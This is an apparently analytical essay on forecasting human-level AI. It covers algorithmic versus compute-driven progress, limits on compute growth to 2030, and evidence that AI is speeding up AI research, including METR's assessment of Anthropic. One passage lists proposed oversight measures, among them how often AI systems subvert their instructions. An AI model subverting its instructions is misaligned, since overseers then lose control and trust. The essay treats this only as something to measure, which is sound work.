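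Suppose compute, T, is 10 and the quality of algorithms, A, is 3, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 30, and doubling A doubles it to 60. But once A passes 10, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases too. If A is already far above T, doubling compute quadruples capability, and someone who believed the usual formula would conclude that algorithms had also become twice as good, even though nobody had discovered anything. Past data would then appear to show rapid progress in ideas, but that progress would stop when compute stopped growing.

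They consider it settled that the usual formula is wrong. That seems right for the formula as an exact description, since one large innovation whose value changes with scale is enough to refute it. But such an innovation doesn't show that the extreme alternative is close to the truth, and they offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, developers would look for ways to use what they had more efficiently, as university researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

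Some evidence supports this explanation. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.5× a year, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and training time can fall for reasons other than needing fewer operations. But Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate that, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, with almost all of the gain coming from the switch to transformers. Neither figure shows what the leading companies would do under a real shortage of compute, since none has had to work under one for years.

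### Data, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Some of the progress credited to algorithms in this accounting comes from better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" as a name for all progress that compute doesn't explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this by training small models, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data. Using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave growth of 1.57× a year, roughly half the usual 3×.

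The proportions could be different for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so they benefit most from careful selection. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the data helped less as compute grew, until using all of it worked best. Better training recipes have often been valuable because they stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. The limited supply of text also limits the gains from selecting better text, unless models can produce good training text themselves.

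Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a different accounting problem. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. This looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including exercises for reinforcement learning, so some of the progress that the formula credits to ideas comes from that spending.

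Reinforcement learning is probably the biggest gap in these estimates. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. Ho also observes that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress consists of running old ideas at larger scale.

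But reinforcement learning uses compute too, and OpenAI was rapidly increasing the amount. The method may also depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. It therefore does little for a model that starts out too weak. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning works better at larger scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Companies publish too little about their spending on reinforcement learning for outsiders to estimate a trend.

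Letting a model work longer on its answers doesn't fit the formula. The first reasoning models performed as well on some maths and science tests as conventional models with ten times the training compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. In terms of effective compute, this is a tenfold gain in efficiency. But much of the benefit comes from extra compute that the user pays for with every question, so part of the trend that looks like better ideas depends on having chips to run the longer answers.

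### What this does to the date

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's models. The number is arbitrary, since nobody knows the real one, but it shows how much depends on the relationship between ideas and compute. In the table, efficiency currently grows 3× a year. In the middle column, it keeps growing at that rate whatever happens to compute. In the last column, its growth slows in proportion to the growth of compute, with both measured in logarithms.

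| Growth in training compute | Years needed if ideas are independent | Years needed if ideas follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2× a year | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| None | 12.6 | Never |

The two assumptions give the same date as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, so past data can't easily distinguish them, but they give different dates once that growth slows. If compute stopped growing and efficiency took twice as long to double, which is about what Forethought's comparison of seven and 13 months implies, the wait would be 25 years. A forecaster who expects a hardware slowdown should therefore adjust the efficiency trend too, which the simplest models don't do.

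If ideas can advance without more hardware, there is more room for sudden progress. A new design as important as the transformer could bring human-level AI forward by years on existing chips, and if AI takes over much of the research, it might find such designs faster than people have. But if useful ideas depend on ever larger training runs, even a vast number of AI systems doing research would have to wait for the hardware.

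Ideas that depend on scale can still cause sudden jumps in progress, because one discovered late delivers its gains all at once. Forethought describes a hypothetical method that would bring a 3× gain today but a 100× gain with the compute of some future year. Larger budgets might also allow kinds of improvement that nobody can test yet, so the pace of past ideas may overstate or understate future progress.

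Errors in estimating efficiency have already affected forecasts. Ho recalls that Cotra's model of AI timelines originally had a median of around 2050, and that the writer Scott Alexander thought this might be more than a decade too late because she had underestimated how fast efficiency was growing. Estimates of that growth have since risen from 3× a year towards 10×, while the evidence that these gains depend on growing compute has become stronger. The higher estimates support earlier dates, but those dates now depend more on compute continuing to grow.

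## How long can computing power keep growing?

The compute used in the largest language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If many of the best ideas also depend on scale, a forecast of human-level AI needs some estimate of how long this growth can last.

Data on recent models are scarce, so the past growth rate is better established than the current one. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, but the largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

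### What the growth consists of

The cost of a training run has grown about 3.5× a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49× as much computing each year as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2× annual growth in the computing used per training run, close to the measured rate.

Some of the extra spending paid for longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects this to stop around 2027. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline has to choose when to start training. If methods and chips together improve by a factor of g each year, starting L years before the deadline allows L years of training, but with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of g^L. The best length is L = 1/ln g. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chips improve 1.35×, g is about 4 and the best length is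 8.6 months. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho guesses, it is 4.6 months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers add chips faster.

The rest comes from larger clusters with better chips. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter article about an Epoch AI study, reports that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips grew 1.6× a year, so better chips must have supplied the remaining factor of 1.6. Growth has been faster recently. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has risen 3.3× a year since August 2024, though with so few sites the true rate could easily be 2.3× or 5.1×.

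The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Training runs can grow twice as fast as the supply only while their developers take a rising share of the world's chips or use a rising share of their own for training.

### What is physically possible by 2030

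In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. At the growth rate it used, 4× a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as training GPT-4 did.

| Limit | Largest possible training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
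| Electric power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation (latency) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the training run projected for 2030 would probably be possible, with power likely to run short first and chips next. That run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Counting from July 2025, developers would reach that size in spring 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year, and around the end of 2030 if it grew threefold. Growth could therefore slow considerably and still meet the 2030 projection.

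Chip supply is so far on track for the 2030 run. In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which suppliers had almost entirely sold in advance until 2026, and the packaging step that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year. It calculated that the 2030 run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

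Some signs suggest that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales can jump when a new generation arrives. For example, shipments of Google's own AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, largely because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

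Electricity is harder to add quickly. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but more efficient chips (4×), lower-precision arithmetic (2×) and longer training (3×) would cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. A later estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute was 4–16 gigawatts. In 2024 new US transmission lines typically took about ten years, and a new power plant could wait five years for a grid connection. But gas and solar plants took less than two years to build, and Epoch AI expected power to cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, so an AI company could afford its own supply.

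So far, the companies have found enough power. The largest sites were approaching one gigawatt in late 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. Developers could also split a training run between sites, since each site can process its own part of the data and exchange updates with the others.

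The data limit is the least certain. The largest known training sets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web about 500 trillion. With 30 times the text and 30 times the parameters, a developer could use 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, which is less than the 2030 run would use. Images, audio and video might triple the data, which would multiply the possible compute by nine. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade and suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. Even if so, a model may have many such abilities to bring out, if OpenAI really did get 18 months of improvement from one base model.

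### Who pays for it

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. By comparison, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

These companies have large businesses outside AI, but their spare cash is running out. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Further growth will depend more on borrowing and outside investors. Epoch AI judged in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That is plausible for a company whose revenue is growing so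 fast, but it offers less reassurance about financing in 2029.

If the companies' spending grows 84% a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much computing each year, they will buy about 2.7× as much computing each year. To buy 5× as much, they would have to multiply their spending by 3.4 annually.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how the leading developers have grown faster than this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute, so they could take over capacity from others. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. They could reach that share sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year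 and OpenAI's 3×, and their compute should be growing faster than their spending because chips keep improving. If their combined share grew 1.5× a year, it would go from 20% to 80% in 3.4 years.

After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the industry. Sustaining 4× annual growth would then require total spending to rise about 2.7× a year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than all American employees earn. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth. Yet on its *Trends in AI* page, it still says that current trends seem set to continue through 2030. Both statements can be true only if the leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry until then, which the spending figures make doubtful.

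### Does a bigger data centre take longer to build?

A slowdown could also begin before the money runs out. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Longer lead times slow growth because investors, not knowing how profitable the next scale-up will be, prefer to pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved the date to about 2035.

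Events since then have mostly gone against this argument. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The same article forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have a capacity of 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Builders complete gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. Investors also haven't waited to see what each step earns. By October 2026 five companies had promised over $3 trillion of future spending, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The argument may still prove right about chip factories, which take the longest to build and which the industry has not yet needed many more of.

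### What a slowdown would do

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000/ln g years.

| Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5× | 4.3 |
| 3× | 6.3 |
| 2× | 10.0 |
| 1.5× | 17.0 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if developers' budgets stopped growing and only chips improved. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar forecast, in which growth becomes three to four times slower after 2027–2029, so that progress that used to take six years takes 20 to 25. The slowdown would probably be more gradual at first, because even with flat spending, companies would add new chips to the ones they already had, and their total compute would keep rising for years.

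The timing of a slowdown also matters. If growth stayed at 5× a year for two more years and then fell to 2× a year, the thousandfold increase would take 7.3 years instead of ten, because computing power would grow 25-fold in the first two years.

Developers could also hide a slowdown for a while by moving chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and running finished models for users. But customers' demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which gives companies a reason to move chips from training to serving customers.

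### An indicator that people can see coming

Compute is unusual among the indicators because companies have to order it years in advance. This leaves public evidence of future compute, while there is no similar evidence of what a 2028 model will be able to do. A data centre that will open in 2028 already needs land, permits and a power supply, and satellites can photograph the building work. Listed companies report their commitments to investors. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations.

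From this kind of evidence, Epoch AI predicted in June 2026 that no data centre would be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected two sites, in Cedar Rapids and at Hyperion, to bring the record back to its trend by early 2028. For record-setting sites, it puts an 80% chance on its estimates being within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and within three months on the opening date. In June it estimated Colossus 2's capacity from July at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and by November the estimate had risen to 1.5 million. This revision is large for five months but small compared with the disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive.

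Orders are less certain than finished buildings. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The $3 trillion includes leases that Meta will pay over as long as 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any particular year. The largest data centre also doesn't necessarily host the largest training run.

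### From chips to a date

If we could forecast compute perfectly, we would know how much companies will put into trying to build human-level AI. To predict when it will arrive, we would also need a model of how ability depends on compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a simple one. They assumed that METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from running experiments, which also need compute. Since the horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at steady rates, they concluded that the two growth rates are proportional:

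future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth),

with growth measured in logarithms. A fall from 5× to 2× a year would make each doubling of the horizon take 2.3 times as long. The 20 months that METR's latest trend implies for getting from a 40-hour horizon to a working year would become almost four years.

One test of part of the forecasting model used two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which only the compute varies and the training method stays the same. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecasting model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability,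 the delay is seven years.

Those dates already look too late. The model used METR's original doubling time of seven months, which has since halved without a comparable jump in compute growth, so the ratio that the model holds fixed has changed. At the latest rate, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before most of the projected slowdowns begin. A slowdown around 2028 matters most for forecasts that put human-level AI in the 2030s or later, and it could push those dates back by many years.

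Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could sustain progress on a fixed supply of chips.

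## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anyone who extends a trend in test scores, time horizons or computing power assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at about their present pace. If AI speeds up their research, the forecast dates are too late. Suppose human-level AI is four years away at the old pace of progress. At twice that pace, it is two years away. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every year, because each generation of models helps more than the last, it is 15 months away.

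The speed of AI research deserves more weight than most indicators because it affects how forecasters should extrapolate the others. A trend measured in 2026 already includes the help that AI gave researchers that year, but further growth in that help would make a straight extrapolation too slow.

### Code, staff time and overall progress

AI companies publish figures on how much code AI writes, how much faster their staff work and how fast their models improve. These figures can differ severalfold, though readers often take any one of them as the speed-up of AI research.

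The amount of code AI writes is the easiest indicator to measure. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and that a typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it used to take 40% of an engineer's time and AI now does it instantly, the remaining work would still take 60% as long as the whole job did before, a speed-up of about 1.7×. Time spent checking the code would reduce that further.

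Staff uplift covers everything the staff do, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try. Overall progress speeds up by less than staff uplift, partly because some progress comes from growth in training compute, which faster researchers don't change. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so people who think ten times faster don't get ten times as many experimental results.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Let s be the share of progress that comes from better methods, and d the factor by which researchers discover those methods faster. Then

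overall speed-up = 1 + s × (d − 1).

If s is a half, researchers must find better methods three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that staff and experimental compute matter about equally and that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Under that assumption, d is the square root of the staff uplift, so a d of 3 requires a ninefold uplift. Her own range for the uplift is 4–9×.

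Compute may be harder to replace than that. If half the time on every project goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments, and staff can't do anything useful while they wait, infinitely fast staff would only double the rate of discovery. The table compares the two assumptions, with s set to one half in both.

| Staff uplift | Overall speed-up if staff can make up for scarce compute | Overall speed-up if half the time goes on waiting |
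|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 2× | 1.21× | 1.17× |
| 4× | 1.50× | 1.30× |
| 10× | 2.08× | 1.41× |
| 100× | 5.50× | 1.49× |

The assumptions lead to very different answers once AI does most of the research work, but they barely differ at low levels of uplift, so evidence from 2025 could not have shown which was more accurate.

### Trials and surveys

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, allowing them to use AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84×. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

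In February, METR (2026) reported an uplift of about 1.2× among developers who had returned from the first trial and 1.04× among new recruits, but thought both figures were probably too low. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Many developers now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is hard to define. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the uplift has grown.

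Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's estimates of their own speed, and participants in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Anthropic's surveys of its staff gave an uplift of about 1.25× at first and about 4× seven months later. A few very high answers can also make the average misleading. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong cites a document that Anthropic released with one of its models, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2× but a mean of more than 3×.

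METR (2026) reviewed the survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could affect the answers. Time savings can also overstate the value of what AI produces. A researcher might get AI to draw twenty charts when one would have been enough. This is much faster than drawing all twenty by hand, but it hardly advances the research. In a larger survey in May, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately.

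*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains what a true fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if, in exchange, its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considered a gain that large very unlikely, but would have radically shortened his AI timelines if he believed it.

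The increase from 1.25× to 4× is better evidence than either figure alone. If staff exaggerated by a similar factor each time, and the questions and respondents stayed comparable, their uplift roughly tripled. But the table suggests that even a 4× uplift would speed up progress by only 1.3–1.5×.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic tried to measure overall progress directly. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined the benchmark scores of unreleased models and internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it did supply free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased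 models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

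METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence that it could not publish. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff disagreed to some extent, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

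METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably had more influence in late 2025. If so, AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its previous rate. On Cotra's assumptions, with s at a half, this requires a staff uplift of about 7×. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to a staff uplift of 2× to 18×, so how much AI helps researchers remains very uncertain.

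Cotra's own estimate is higher, at around 10×, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after months of rapid progress researchers need more help to keep up the pace. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×. The closeness of the two figures is weaker evidence than it may seem, since her calculation could have produced numbers several times larger or smaller.

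METR's estimate was higher than many people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3× for the year. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5× in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7× in a report on a Haiku model. In August the company had said in a public document that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2×, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97× from one of the indicators in the private version.

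The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement but matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

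Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed evidence. METR also says that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The assessment is therefore more like testimony from a well-informed witness than an experiment others could repeat. It is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own account, particularly because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but weaker than published data.

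### Was AI the cause?

The public data also fit an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to the assessment by breaking down Epoch AI's index by company. Scores began rising roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. If reasoning had caused one doubling and AI assistance another, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before reasoning models, and it isn't. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

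This is a serious alternative, and METR partly accepts it for late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the internal evidence, attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement.

Future index scores may not settle the question either. A one-off improvement in training should make Anthropic's scores rise along a steeper but straight line. Growing help from AI might bend the line upwards, but if Cotra is right that improvements get harder to find, the help has to keep growing just to keep the line straight. A straight line would therefore fit both explanations, and only a clear upward bend would favour growing help from AI.

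Another possibility is that Anthropic gained a lot at once by moving to Mythos, a family of larger models. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of public models alone could fit such a jump with no change of pace before or after it, but the unreleased models that METR included rule out a jump without acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. This is still a substantial acceleration, but on Cotra's assumptions, with s at a half, it requires a staff uplift of only about 5×, compared with 9× for a doubling of the pace.

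### Google DeepMind's account

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to a faster launch schedule.

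AI could be a major factor and still speed up progress only slightly. If it made Google DeepMind's staff twice as fast, overall progress would speed up by only about a fifth under either of the table's assumptions, and a manager might reasonably call that help major. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The remark is therefore much weaker evidence than METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was an outside attempt to measure the speed-up.

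### Could the acceleration continue?

Progress in AI won't necessarily keep accelerating just because AI speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation might not cause one, if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or some other input runs short. They roughly estimate that for progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or compute, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive.

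With the index rising 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by seven. So AI's contribution was already large but well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues based the 9% on reported uplift among engineers and published it in September, before METR's assessment. They thought the figure was rising, and an uplift close to 10× would raise it further.

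In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and several forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of it. He finds it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. If AI's help did nearly double the pace, a shortage of compute can't limit progress as much as in the last column of the table, where the speed-up never exceeds 1.5×. But compute could still become limiting later. The most valuable new methods may also work only at larger scale, in which case a fixed supply of chips would slow their discovery.

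METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that models soon might, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

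Choosing experiments better would ease a shortage of compute. Suppose AI chose them so well that each discovery needed half as much compute, and researchers spent half as long waiting for results. In the harsher version of the worked example, a 10× staff uplift would then speed up overall progress by about 2.2× instead of 1.4×.

On one test of research judgement, models still do worse than people. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety, and models pick the one in each pair that they think experienced researchers prefer. People agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. But TASTE rewards agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could lose marks for disagreeing with them.

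### What companies could report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what the effects are. They argue that benchmarks leave too much out, because most test software engineering and few test the choice of research ideas. Some of the measures concern safety, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and whether people catch AI's mistakes, while others would help forecasters directly.

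| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people with AI | Whether AI really saves time or improves results | Expensive, and people may refuse to work without AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing the work to checking it | Requires time-tracking software |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies still need as many people | Depends on hiring budgets as well |
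| How companies divide their compute | How much goes to experiments and to AI systems doing research | Outsiders can make only rough estimates |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing salaries with chips | Also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| What AI may do without permission | How much companies trust it with real decisions | A company may grant permission too early or too late |

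No single measure would be enough to show that AI is automating research. If capital's share rose while the number of researchers kept growing, the company might just be scaling up. If researchers also spent most of their time checking AI's work and progress sped up, automation would be the more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with staff surveys and simple accounting figures, and that outside groups estimate headcount and compute from public sources.

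Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for some of the same information, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The share of advances would be especially useful because it measures AI's contribution to research without relying on staff to guess how much time they saved. Somebody would still have to decide who deserves credit when a person suggests an idea and AI makes it work.

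Outsiders mainly see the models that companies release. They can't see how much better the internal models are, or how much computing power the companies give them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI as members of the public do. Even someone with access to the same model could therefore underestimate what it does for the company.

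Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

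## How are indicators turned into a date?

Forecasters would need a model to turn indicators into a date even if they had all the data they ask AI companies to publish. A model needs a measured quantity, a rule for how the quantity grows, and a threshold that marks the milestone. Extending METR's trend to a working year is a simple example. The quantity is the time horizon, the rule is a doubling every 3.6 months, and the threshold is 2,000 hours.

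Forecasters can check the quantity and its past growth against data, but they have to guess the threshold or argue for it, because no AI has reached it yet. Much of the history of these models has been a search for a less arbitrary threshold.

### Thresholds from the brain

The oldest approach is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and when machines will match it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach to predict human-level AI in 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

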